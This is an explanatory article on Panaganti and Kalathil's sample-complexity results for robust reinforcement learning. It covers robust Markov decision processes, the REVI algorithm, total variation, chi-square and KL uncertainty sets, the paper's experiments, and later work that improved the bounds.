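# Panaganti and Kalathil on the sample complexity of robust reinforcement learning with a generative model

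## Robust Markov decision processes and the case for robust policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. This takes a great deal of trial and error, which is slow and sometimes dangerous on a real robot, so engineers usually train the decision rule in a simulator and then transfer it to the robot. No simulator is exact, and the real robot may weigh more than its model, meet more friction, or act on each command a little later. A rule that did well in simulation can then do badly on the robot. Robust reinforcement learning tries to avoid this by looking for a rule that performs well in every environment close to the simulator, including the worst of them.

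Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, asked how many simulated steps an algorithm needs to find a robust policy to a given accuracy and with high probability. Their answer depends on how one measures closeness to the simulator.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set S of states (the situations the robot can be in), a finite set A of actions, a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, and a transition model P, which gives the probability P_{s,a}(s') that the next state is s'. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its value from state s is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

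V_{π,P}(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The same quantity goes by the name of effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of steps that matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

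Anyone who knows P can find the best policy by value iteration. The procedure starts from a guess V₀ and repeats

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P_{s,a}(s') V_k(s') ].

Each pass looks one step ahead, uses the previous guess to value everything after that step, and multiplies the largest error over all states by at most γ. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use this in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* to show that (1/(1−γ)) · log(initial error/ε) passes are enough for accuracy ε. At γ = 0.99, starting from zero, about 690 passes bring every value within 0.1 of the truth, however many states there are. In each state, the best policy takes the action that attains the maximum.

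### A set of models in place of one

In 2005 Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui worked out what becomes of this theory when nobody knows P exactly. A robust Markov decision process keeps the states, actions and rewards but replaces P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, a collection of transition models any one of which might be the real one. Panaganti and Kalathil build theirs around the nominal model P°, the transition probabilities of the simulator. For each state-action pair, the set 𝒫_{s,a} contains every distribution p over next states with

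D(p, P°_{s,a}) ≤ c_r,

where D measures how far apart two distributions are and the radius c_r fixes the size of the set. As the radius shrinks to zero the ordinary problem returns. The paper treats three choices of D: total variation, chi-square and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Total variation is the easiest to picture. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which equals the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

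The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst model in the set,

V^π(s) = inf_{P∈𝒫} V_{π,P}(s),

and an optimal robust policy is one that makes this worst case as good as possible in every state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the problem as a game. The agent picks actions to raise the reward, and an opponent that the literature calls nature picks transition probabilities from the set to lower it.

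How hard the game is to solve depends on how freely nature may choose. Panaganti and Kalathil assume rectangularity, which means that nature may choose the worst case separately for each state-action pair. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with a state in which two actions, a and b, can each lead to the same next state. If the uncertainty set allows each of the two probabilities to lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the set is rectangular because the choices are independent. If it requires b's probability to be twice a's, choosing one probability fixes the other, so the set is not rectangular in this sense.

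In real systems, one uncertain quantity often affects transitions in many states. For example, the floor under a robot has roughly one friction coefficient, which affects every movement. A rectangular uncertainty set wide enough to cover the plausible coefficients also contains models in which friction is high in one place and low in the next, depending on whichever lowers the robot's return more. The robust policy then guards against physically impossible models and may be more cautious than necessary.

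Without rectangularity, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on all large instances. The best policy may also have to be randomised and depend on the past. Suilen and colleagues note that with rectangularity and a convex uncertainty set, evaluation takes polynomial time and the agent loses nothing by using a fixed, deterministic rule. They also cite Iyengar's result that, if both sides' policies depend only on the current state, the robust value is the same whether nature must commit to one model for good or may choose again at every visit.

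These facts rest on the robust Bellman equation, which the best robust value V* satisfies:

V*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ inf_{p∈𝒫_{s,a}} Σ_{s'} p(s') V*(s') ].

The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the expected next-state value with a worst-case mean, the lowest expected next-state value that any distribution in the set gives. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 10 and with probability 0.1 to a state worth 0. The nominal mean is 9. With total variation and a radius of 0.2, the worst distribution moves 0.2 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, and the worst-case mean is 7. Rectangularity lets this minimisation run over the distributions for one state-action pair at a time; otherwise it would have to run over whole transition models. Repeating the update from any starting guess gives robust value iteration, whose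 errors shrink by the factor γ at each pass, as in ordinary value iteration.

### How much a non-robust policy can lose

Engineers had long argued informally that a policy tuned to one model is fragile, and Panaganti and Kalathil set out to prove it. Their robustness gap theorem states that there is a robust Markov decision process in which the best policy for the nominal model has a robust value at least c/(1−γ) below the best robust value, where c is a positive constant.

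The proof is an example with two states, 0 and 1, two actions, left and right, and an uncertainty set of just two models, P° and P'. Transitions and rewards are deterministic. Moving right from state 0 gives a reward of −100γ/99 and leads to state 1. Moving right in state 1 gives a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0, and an agent that moves left in state 0 stays there. In the nominal model P°, an agent that moves right in state 1 stays there and can collect the reward at every step. In P', the same move sends it back to state 0, where it must take the negative reward again to return to state 1.

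Take the policy that always moves right, starting from state 0. Under P° it pays once and then collects forever, for a value of γ/(1−γ) − 100γ/99. This is positive whenever γ exceeds 0.01, so always moving right is the best policy for the nominal model. Under P' it goes round in a circle. Each round trip takes two steps and brings in −100γ/99 + γ = −γ/99, a small loss, and the losses add up to −γ/(99(1−γ²)). An agent that stays in state 0 earns nothing and loses nothing in either model. Since every trip to state 1 loses money under P', no policy can have a worst case above 0, and staying put is optimal in the robust sense. At γ = 0.99 the values from state 0 are these:

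| Policy | Value under P° | Value under P' | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move right (best for P°) | 98 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Stay in state 0 (robust) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two robust values is γ/(99(1−γ²)). Because 1 − γ² = (1−γ)(1+γ) and 1+γ is at most 2, the gap is at least γ/(198(1−γ)), which is the theorem with c = γ/198. With rewards between 0 and 1, all values lie between 0 and the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so the values of two policies can't differ by more than that. The gap grows at the same rate as this upper limit, which is why Panaganti and Kalathil said informally in their conference talk that in the worst case a non-robust policy can be "as bad as an arbitrary policy in an order sense".

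That claim concerns only the order of growth, which hides the constant, and here the constant is tiny. At γ = 0.99 the non-robust policy falls short by 0.5 on a scale of 100, far less than an arbitrary policy could lose. The table is also odd evidence for robustness, since the robust policy gives up 98 in the nominal model to avoid losing 0.5 in the other. Someone maximising the probability-weighted average over the two models would stay put only if they were more than 99.4 per cent sure of P'.

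A smaller flaw is that the reward for moving right from state 0 is about −1, outside the range from 0 to 1 that the paper assumes. This is easy to fix by adding the same constant to every reward and then rescaling, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. At γ = 0.99, the fix halves the gap, to about 0.25.

The theorem is sound, and a different example, not in the paper, supports it better. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. A risky action gives no reward at first, then leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever under the nominal model, or 0 forever under the alternative. At γ = 0.99, the safe policy has a value of 50 in both models, while the risky one has a value of 99 in the first and 0 in the second. In the worst case, the non-robust choice now loses half the possible range, and the robust choice gives up 49 under the nominal model to prevent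 that loss. Ignoring model error can therefore cause large losses, but an existence theorem cannot establish whether they occur in a given application or whether avoiding them justifies a lower value under the nominal model. Both depend on the application and the radius.

### Learning from samples

Robust value iteration needs the nominal probabilities P°, but the user of a simulator seldom has them because they are implicit in the code. The usual abstraction of this situation is the generative model, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. The learner can sample any state-action pair (s,a) any number of times, and each sample is a next state drawn independently from P°_{s,a}. It therefore never has to reach a rarely visited state before sampling from it. Chen and colleagues point out that this removes the problem of exploration and isolates the purely statistical one.

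In the robust problem, the samples come only from the nominal model. Sampling from every model in the uncertainty set is clearly infeasible, as Panaganti and Kalathil remark, because the set contains infinitely many models. The learner is given the radius of the set, which the designer chooses, and must estimate from the nominal samples how badly a policy could perform under the other models.

The sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices to learn, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best in every state. If the learner draws N next states for each state-action pair, the total is N|S||A| samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

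For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner will face the nominal model itself, the answer is known. Up to constants and logarithms it is

|S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²).

Mohammad Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen proved in 2013 that no algorithm can use fewer samples than this on the hardest instances. Their own upper bound matched the lower bound only with very large samples. A 2018 algorithm by Aaron Sidford and co-workers matched it for ε up to 1, and in 2020 Gen Li and co-workers covered the whole meaningful range, up to ε = 1/(1−γ). The formula is therefore minimax optimal, and every robust bound is compared with it. With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it gives a billion samples, or a million per state-action pair. Doubling the effective horizon multiplies the number of samples by eight.

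The number of samples required by the formula grows in proportion to |S|, although the transition model has about |S|²|A| unknown entries. An algorithm can therefore find a nearly optimal policy with too little data to estimate the transition model accurately.

The other is the cubic dependence on the horizon, 1/(1−γ). A straightforward analysis gives a fourth power, because N samples leave an error of about 1/((1−γ)√N) in each average of next-state values, and these errors can add up to 1/((1−γ)²√N) over the horizon. Chen and colleagues save one factor of the horizon by using the variance of the next-state value. This variance cannot be at its maximum at every step of a run, since the variances along the way must add up to the variance of a total reward that never exceeds 1/(1−γ).

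No comparable formula existed for the robust problem in 2021. After sixteen years of work, planning with a known nominal model was well understood for many kinds of uncertainty set. Some algorithms learned from samples, including a robust form of Q-learning from 2017 and an earlier method by Panaganti and Kalathil, but their guarantees were asymptotic. They ensured convergence as the number of samples went to infinity but did not bound the number needed for a given accuracy. Robust methods based on deep neural networks had been tested in experiments, but the policies they learned had no guarantees. Finite-sample results were only beginning to appear. Zhou and co-workers had published a bound for KL sets in 2021, and while Panaganti and Kalathil's paper was under review, they learned that Yang, Zhang and Zhang had obtained similar bounds with a different approach.

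## The robust empirical value iteration algorithm

Panaganti and Kalathil analysed robust empirical value iteration (REVI), which estimates the nominal model from samples and then plans as if the estimate were exact. The algorithm has four steps.

1. For every state-action pair (s,a), draw N next states from the generative model.
2. Estimate each nominal probability by a frequency, P̂_{s,a}(s') = N(s,a,s')/N, where N(s,a,s') counts how often s' came up.
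3. Build the uncertainty set around the estimate. The set 𝒫̂_{s,a} contains every distribution p with D(p, P̂_{s,a}) ≤ c_r.
4. Starting from Q₀ = 0, compute V_k(s) = max_a Q_k(s,a) and Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ inf_{p∈𝒫̂_{s,a}} Σ_{s'} p(s') V_k(s'), K times over. In each state, the output policy takes the action with the largest Q_K(s,a).

Step 4 applies the robust Bellman update, using the estimated uncertainty set in place of the true one. Q_k(s,a) approximates the robust value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

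All the sampling happens in the first step, and every later pass reuses the same counts, so a larger K costs computing time but no samples. Panaganti and Kalathil set K to at least

log(8γ/(ε(1−γ)²)) / log(1/γ),

which is about 1,120 passes at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. Plain value iteration gets the values themselves right with fewer. The extra passes are there because a small error in the values can mislead the greedy policy at every step, so that the policy may lose up to 2γ/(1−γ) times the error, or 198 times at γ = 0.99. With K this large, stopping early accounts for at most a quarter of the allowed loss ε. The rest is left for sampling error, which N must keep small, and the paper's theorems state how large N has to be for each distance.

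The radius c_r accounts for the difference between the simulator and the real system, which cannot be learned from any amount of simulated data. It does not control sampling error. REVI centers the uncertainty set on the estimated model and keeps the radius that the designer chose for the true nominal model, however few the samples.

### Three ways to measure closeness

For a distribution p over next states and the nominal distribution P°, both for the same state-action pair, the three distances are

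- total variation: ½ Σ_{s'} |p(s') − P°(s')|
- chi-square: Σ_{s'} (p(s') − P°(s'))² / P°(s')
- KL: Σ_{s'} p(s') log( p(s') / P°(s') ).

Chi-square and KL both divide by P°(s'). If the nominal model never leads to some state, any distribution that gives this state positive probability is infinitely far away, so it is excluded at every radius. Chi-square and KL sets therefore contain only reweightings of outcomes that the simulator already produces. A total variation set also contains models that send the agent to new states, as long as the total probability moved is within the radius. A chi-square or KL set gives no protection against the real robot failing in a way the simulator cannot reproduce.

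The restriction also applies to the estimate. A state with nominal probability 0.001 has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws. If it doesn't appear, its estimated probability is zero, and REVI with a chi-square or KL set plans as though the state could never occur.

### From a minimisation to an easier maximisation

Step 4 hides a good deal of work. Each worst-case mean is a minimum over |S| unknown probabilities, and REVI needs one for every state-action pair on every pass. Panaganti and Kalathil use dual formulas from Iyengar's 2005 paper, which replace the minimum by a maximum over other variables. Writing E and Var for the mean and variance under P°, and V for the next-state values, the worst-case means are

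- total variation: max over 0 ≤ μ ≤ V of E[V−μ] − c_r · (max(V−μ) − min(V−μ))
- chi-square: max over 0 ≤ μ ≤ V of E[V−μ] − √( c_r · Var[V−μ] )
- KL: max over λ ≥ 0 of −c_r λ − λ log E[exp(−V/λ)].

Here μ is a vector with one entry per state and λ is a single number. At λ = 0, the KL expression is defined as its limit, which is the lowest value among the states reachable under P°.

With μ = 0, the total variation formula assumes that nature moves a probability of c_r from the best next state to the worst, which lowers the mean by c_r times the difference between their values. For chi-square, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that no distribution within radius c_r can lower the mean by more than √c_r standard deviations. Both limits can be too pessimistic when the radius is large, because nature cannot take more probability from the best state than that state has. The vector μ corrects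 for this by lowering some of the values before the limit is applied. The result is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case mean, and the best choice of μ makes it exact. That choice always trims the highest values to a common cap, so the algorithm can search over one number, the cap, instead of |S| numbers.

The KL formula rests on a different inequality. For any λ > 0 and any distribution p, the mean of V under p is at least −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] minus λ times the KL distance from P° to p. That distance is at most c_r within the set, so the expression in the formula is a lower bound on the mean, and the best λ again makes the bound exact. The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V(s')/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The best states therefore lose the largest share of their probability, but they never lose all of it unless λ is zero.

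Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 10, 5 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal mean is 6.5 and the variance is 15.25. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case mean is 6.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 under total variation and 6.5 − √(0.1 × 15.25), or about 5.27, under chi-square. Neither calculation requires trimming any values. For KL, the best λ is about 9.15, and the worst-case mean is about 4.70.

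| | Nominal | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state worth 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Probability of the state worth 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Probability of the state worth 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Mean at radius 0.1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.27 | 4.70 |
| Mean at radius 0.8 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.01 | 1.49 |

The table gives the probabilities at radius 0.1. Under total variation, probability moves directly from the best state to the worst, and the middle state's probability stays the same. The other two distances penalize concentrated changes more, so some of the probability taken from the best state goes to the middle one.

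The same radius produces different degrees of caution under different distances. At 0.1 the KL set is the most pessimistic of the three and total variation the least. At 0.8 total variation is the most pessimistic, because the worst-case model can then put all the probability on the worthless state. The order changes because the loss under total variation starts out proportional to the radius, while under chi-square it grows with the square root of the radius, which is relatively large for small radii. For small radii, KL behaves much like chi-square with twice the radius. A designer who switches distances therefore has to choose a new radius, and a comparison of sample complexities at the same c_r does not compare equally cautious policies.

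### Experiments on two small problems

Panaganti and Kalathil ran REVI on two standard test problems, each with a total variation set and a chi-square set. They computed the worst-case means with the numerical library SciPy. They did not test the KL set, which has by far the largest bound of the three. An experiment might have indicated whether that many samples are necessary.

In the Gambler's Problem, a gambler with between 1 and 99 dollars bets on successive coin flips until she reaches 100 dollars or runs out of money. She gains her stake on heads and loses it on tails, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The nominal coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The radius is 0.4 for total variation and 0.2 for chi-square.

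FrozenLake8x8 is a Gym test environment in which an agent crosses a grid of 64 tiles to reach a goal without falling into the water. The ice is slippery, so by default a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Panaganti and Kalathil raised this probability to 0.4 for the nominal model and used radii of 0.7 for total variation and 0.35 for chi-square.

For both problems, Panaganti and Kalathil computed the exact robust values from the true nominal model and measured how far REVI's values were from them. With N = 5,000, the error fell quickly from pass to pass, as the contraction by γ guarantees. Averaged over 10 random seeds, the error also fell as N grew. The experiments confirm that the algorithm converges, but they don't test the theoretical dependence on |S| or the horizon, because neither problem was run at several sizes or discount factors.

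Other tests ran the learned policies in altered environments and counted successes in 1,000 trials. In the gambler's problem, the altered coin had a probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.7. The non-robust policy's success rate dropped drastically as the probability of heads fell, and the optimal robust policy consistently outperformed it on the altered coins. REVI's policies, learned with N = 100, 500 and 3,000, came close to the optimal robust policy once N was large enough.

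A simplified version without discounting shows why the non-robust policy is fragile. If the gambler wins each flip with probability 0.6, her best plan is to bet one dollar at a time, and starting with 50 dollars she almost never fails. If the probability is 0.4, the same plan succeeds about once in 640 million games, whereas staking all 50 dollars on one flip succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A robust gambler who plans for the 0.4 coin therefore makes the large bet. If the coin is the nominal one, she wins 60 per cent of her games instead of nearly all of them.

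On the frozen lake, the test environments lowered the probability of moving in the intended direction from 0.4 to 0.2 and, with some further probability, replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. The robust policy again did consistently better than the non-robust one as the random actions became more frequent. Under the standard rules of the game, the agent can slip sideways but never backwards, whereas a random action can take it backwards. Every test environment with random actions therefore lies outside the chi-square set, whatever its radius, so the guarantee does not cover the chi-square policy's encouraging results there.

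These tests also differ from the theory by changing one or two parameters everywhere at once, rather than choosing the worst transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair. This is closer to how a real simulator goes wrong. The results show that planning for the worst case can help with such ordinary errors, at least on two small problems.

The radius that performed best in the paper's frozen lake tests, 1.2, does not fit the paper's definition of total variation. To choose a radius, Panaganti and Kalathil computed the optimal robust policy for total variation radii of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.6, and tested each in 1,000 games at several rates of random action. But total variation, with its factor of one half, cannot exceed 1. Every radius from 1 upwards gives the same set, containing all distributions, so 1.2 could do better than 1.1 or 1.5 only by chance or because of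 how ties between actions were broken.

The likely explanation is that the experiments used the ℓ1 distance, the sum of absolute differences without the one half, which can be as large as 2. The slides of Panaganti and Kalathil's conference talk label the frozen-lake plot "ℓ1 uncertainty set". In both experiments, the total variation radius is also exactly twice the chi-square radius, so halving it would make the two radii equal. For the gambler, the ℓ1 reading gives the two sets similar ranges, with heads probabilities down to 0.4 in the total variation set and about 0.38 in the chi-square set. Both conventions are common. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) leaves out the one half and has c_r/2 in its dual formula where Panaganti and Kalathil have c_r. If the explanation is right, the reported radii of 0.4,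 0.7 and 1.2 correspond to 0.2, 0.35 and 0.6 in the paper's definition, but the theorems are unaffected.

The search for the radius also has a practical problem. It chose a radius by testing the resulting policies in the altered environments, which stand in for the real world. An engineer who could run a thousand trials of each candidate policy on the real system would have much less need for a robust one. Panaganti and Kalathil offered the search only as a demonstration and did not pursue a fuller study.

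### What REVI requires, and later work without some of it

REVI needs samples from every state-action pair and a table with an entry for each, which limits it to small problems. It also needs a rectangular uncertainty set with a radius chosen by hand. Later papers relaxed the data and size restrictions, and others applied the approach to different objectives.

Panaganti and Kalathil, with Zaiyan Xu and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, dropped the generative model within the year. Their *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) introduced Robust Fitted Q-Iteration, which learns an approximately optimal robust policy from a fixed dataset. The algorithm replaces the table with a fitted function so that it can handle large state spaces, but it has to assume that the data cover the relevant states and actions well enough.

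An agent that learns online has no dataset and can't freely choose where to sample. Ghosh and colleagues designed an algorithm for this setting that adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. With a chi-square uncertainty set and episodes of H steps, it needs on the order of H⁵(1+c_r)|S||A|/ε² samples, which they proved minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. They left out total variation because the worst-case transitions could then take the agent to states it hardly ever visits in training and so has learned almost nothing about.

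Tree search does not need the full table because it explores only what can follow from the current state. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) added worst-case expected values to Monte Carlo tree search. Their method allows for errors in both rewards and transitions. They proved that the error of the value estimate at the current state shrinks as 1/√n after n simulated runs, the same rate as without robustness. They again tested on the Gambler's Problem and Frozen Lake.

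Two further papers keep the generative model but change the goal. For systems that run indefinitely, such as queues, the long-run average reward can be more suitable than a discounted sum, but without discounting the Bellman update no longer shrinks errors by a factor γ. Roch, Atia and colleagues (2025), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used a different iteration to address this and obtained a bound of order |S||A|h²/ε², where h measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run. Their result covers sets defined by norms, including total variation, but not chi-square or KL.

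The other new goal is to maximise the worst-case reward while keeping a second quantity, such as a measure of safety, above a threshold in its own worst case. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, showed that a policy based only on the current state can then be suboptimal even with rectangular sets, because the best action may depend on how much of the safety requirement the agent has already met. Their algorithm adds this amount to the state and needs on the order of |S||A|H⁵/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of both the best reward and the threshold.

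All five papers use a rectangular uncertainty set and fix its radius in advance. Estimating the radius requires observations of the real system or an engineer's knowledge of what the simulator leaves out.

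## The bounds for total variation and chi-square sets

Panaganti and Kalathil proved a separate bound on REVI's sample needs for each distance. Their Theorem 1, for total variation sets, requires

N ≥ 72γ²|S| / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) · log( 144γ|S||A| / (δε(1−γ)²) )

samples per state-action pair, along with the minimum number of passes K given earlier. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the robust value of the learned policy is then within ε of the best in every state. Over all pairs, the total is of order |S|²|A|/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which exceeds the ordinary rate by a factor of |S|/(1−γ).

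Theorem 2 gives the same guarantee for chi-square sets, with the same K and

N ≥ 64γ²(1+2c_r)|S| / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) · log( 192γ|S||A| / (δε(1−γ)²) ).

This bound grows with the radius, which does not appear in Theorem 1 at all.

Consider a problem the size of the frozen lake, with 64 states and 4 actions, and let γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Values lie between 0 and 10, so ε is a tenth of the scale. Theorem 1 requires 63 passes and about 6.7×10⁸ samples per state-action pair, or 1.7×10¹¹ in total. For a chi-square set of radius 0.4, Theorem 2 requires about 1.1×10⁹ samples per pair. The experiments used at most 5,000 per pair. Some of this difference is expected, because the theorems must hold for the hardest problems of a given size, but much of it comes from the proof.

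### From three errors to one

Let a hat mark values computed with the uncertainty set around the estimated model. The loss of the learned policy π_K splits into

V* − V^{π_K} = (V* − V̂*) + (V̂* − V̂^{π_K}) + (V̂^{π_K} − V^{π_K}).

The middle difference is the loss from stopping after K passes, and it involves no sampling error. It is at most 2γ^{K+1}/(1−γ)², because each pass shrinks the value error by a factor of γ and the greedy policy's loss is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the error that remains.

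The other two differences compare values under the true and the estimated set, and the same argument bounds both. For a given state-action pair, write w(V) for the worst-case mean of V over the true set and ŵ(V) for the one over the estimated set. For any policy π, the robust Bellman equation gives

V^π(s) − V̂^π(s) = γ[w(V^π) − w(V̂^π)] + γ[w(V̂^π) − ŵ(V̂^π)].

The first bracket compares two value vectors under the same set. If no entry of the two vectors differs by more than d, their means under any one distribution differ by at most d, and so do their worst-case means. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. The first bracket is therefore no larger than the largest difference between V^π and V̂^π, and moving it to the left-hand side leaves

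max_s |V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ γ/(1−γ) · max_{s,a} |w(V̂^π) − ŵ(V̂^π)|.

An error made in one step can grow by at most a factor of the effective horizon, so the main task in the proof is to bound the error of a single worst-case mean.

### Why the usual inequality fails

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the one-step error is the difference between a mean and a sample average. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for a fixed vector with entries between 0 and 1/(1−γ), this difference exceeds (1/(1−γ))·√(log(2/δ)/(2N)) with probability at most δ.

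Unlike a sample average, the estimated worst-case mean is biased. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.2 and otherwise to a state worth 0. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the worst model gives the good outcome probability 0, so the true worst-case mean is 0. The estimate is never negative, but it is positive whenever the observed frequency of the good outcome exceeds 0.2. With 100 samples, it averages about 0.16. For all three distances, the worst-case mean is a convex function of the nominal distribution, so for a fixed value vector the estimate is too optimistic on average.

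Panaganti and Kalathil got around the bias with the dual formulas. Under total variation, w(V) and ŵ(V) are both maxima over μ of an expression that depends on the nominal distribution only through the mean of V − μ. The term containing c_r is identical in the two and cancels, which is why the radius is missing from Theorem 1. Since two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the expressions inside them,

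|w(V) − ŵ(V)| ≤ 2 max_μ |Σ_{s'} (P̂_{s,a}(s') − P°_{s,a}(s')) μ(s')|,

where μ ranges over all vectors with entries of size at most 1/(1−γ). For any single μ, the right-hand side is an ordinary sampling error again. But the bound must hold for infinitely many vectors at once.

A covering argument reduces the infinitely many vectors μ to a finite number. It uses a grid dense enough that every μ lies within η of a grid vector, applies Hoeffding's inequality to each grid vector, and adds up the probabilities of failure. Replacing μ by its neighbour on the grid adds at most 2η to the error. In |S| dimensions the grid may need (3/(η(1−γ)))^|S| vectors, which is about 10²⁴⁴ in the example. N depends only on the logarithm of this number, but that logarithm is proportional to |S|. In the example, covering the whole grid takes about 60 times as many samples as a single vector would.

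This adds the extra factor |S|. The one-step error is now about (1/(1−γ))·√(|S|/N), and the horizon multiplies it by another 1/(1−γ). Setting the result equal to ε and solving for N gives |S|/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

If V were fixed in advance, the grid would only need to cover one number, the cap to which the best μ trims V. But REVI computes V̂^{π_K} from the same samples as the estimated model, so V̂^{π_K} could happen to be a vector on which those samples are especially misleading. A bound over all vectors rules this out, but it requires the large grid.

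### The standard deviation in the chi-square case

The chi-square formula also contains √(c_r·Var), so the proof must control the error in the estimated standard deviation. Panaganti and Kalathil used a 2009 inequality by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, which shows that the sample standard deviation is off by more than (1/(1−γ))·√(2 log(2/δ)/N) with probability at most δ. This margin is only twice Hoeffding's margin for the mean. The required N depends on c_r because the formula multiplies the error by √c_r, and N grows with the square of the error.

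The constants in Theorem 2 are slightly too small. Its proof combines the errors of the mean and the standard deviation in a way that fails for radii above 1/16, and the logarithm in the theorem is calculated for a coarser grid than the proof uses. Correcting both roughly doubles N in the example but leaves the order of growth unchanged. The paper's shorthand also gives the rate as proportional to c_r, which is misleading for small radii because the factor is 1 + 2c_r, so the bound does not vanish as the radius shrinks.

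### Removing the factor |S|

Panaganti and Kalathil wrote that the covering argument seemed necessary for a tractable bound and left open whether the extra factors of |S| and 1/(1−γ) were fundamental.

The concurrent work had the same two factors. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compared the true and estimated values of all policies at once, using a grid of value vectors and the fact that there are only |A|^|S| deterministic policies. In the notation used here, their total variation bound is

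|S|²|A|(1+c_r)² / (c_r²(1−γ)⁴ε²),

up to logarithms. It exceeds Panaganti and Kalathil's by a factor of about 12 at a radius of 0.4 and about 10,000 at a radius of 0.01. Yang and colleagues traced the growth to their dual formula, whose variables range over an ever larger interval as the radius shrinks. Since the robust problem turns into the ordinary one in that limit, the growth belongs to the proof. They went further than Panaganti and Kalathil in two respects, treating sets in which nature's choices for different actions in a state are linked, and proving the first lower bounds for total variation and chi-square sets. Both lower bounds fall as the radius grows, and they concluded that robust learning can need fewer samples than ordinary learning. But their upper bounds were all above the ordinary rate, so they had not shown this.

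In 2023 Zaiyan Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil removed a factor of |S| for problems that end after H steps, with a bound of order |S||A|H⁵/ε². Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and draws fresh samples for each one. The value vector for later steps is then independent of the samples used at the current step, so the proof does not have to cover all possible vectors. In the same year Pierre Clavier, Erwan Le Pennec and Matthieu Geist obtained a bound of order |S||A|/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for discounted problems with sets defined by norms, which include total variation. For sufficiently small sets they reached the ordinary cubic rate.

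Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, settled the total variation case for nearly all radii. Their algorithm, distributionally robust value iteration, is essentially REVI. It estimates the same frequencies and repeats the same update, so the improved bound comes entirely from the analysis.

They avoided the large grid with a leave-one-out argument from the theory of ordinary reinforcement learning. To study the error at a state s, they build an auxiliary model that replaces the sampled transitions out of s with a fixed rule and adjusts the reward there so that the values stay almost the same. For any fixed adjustment, the model's value vector does not depend on the samples drawn at s, so the usual inequalities apply to it. The right adjustment does depend on those samples, but it is a single number, so a grid for it adds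 only a logarithm to N, whereas a grid for |S| numbers multiplies N by |S|.

### Total variation: no harder than ordinary learning

For total variation, Shi and colleagues obtained

|S||A| / ((1−γ)² max{1−γ, c_r} ε²),

up to logarithms, and proved a lower bound of the same order. The rate equals the ordinary one for radii up to 1−γ and falls in proportion to 1/c_r beyond that.

The reason is that a total variation set always lets nature move a probability of c_r to the worst state. Let M be the highest robust value of a policy over all states and m the lowest. From the state with value M, the agent receives a reward of at most 1, and nature can then send it to the worst state with probability c_r, whatever the nominal model. Hence

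M ≤ 1 + γ[(1−c_r)M + c_r m].

Subtracting m from both sides and using m ≥ 0 gives M − m ≤ 1 + γ(1−c_r)(M − m), and therefore

M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1−c_r)).

Without robustness, the limit on the range of values is 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 and c_r = 0.4, robustness lowers this limit from 10 to about 2.2, because a good starting state is worth less when nature can send the agent to the worst state at any step.

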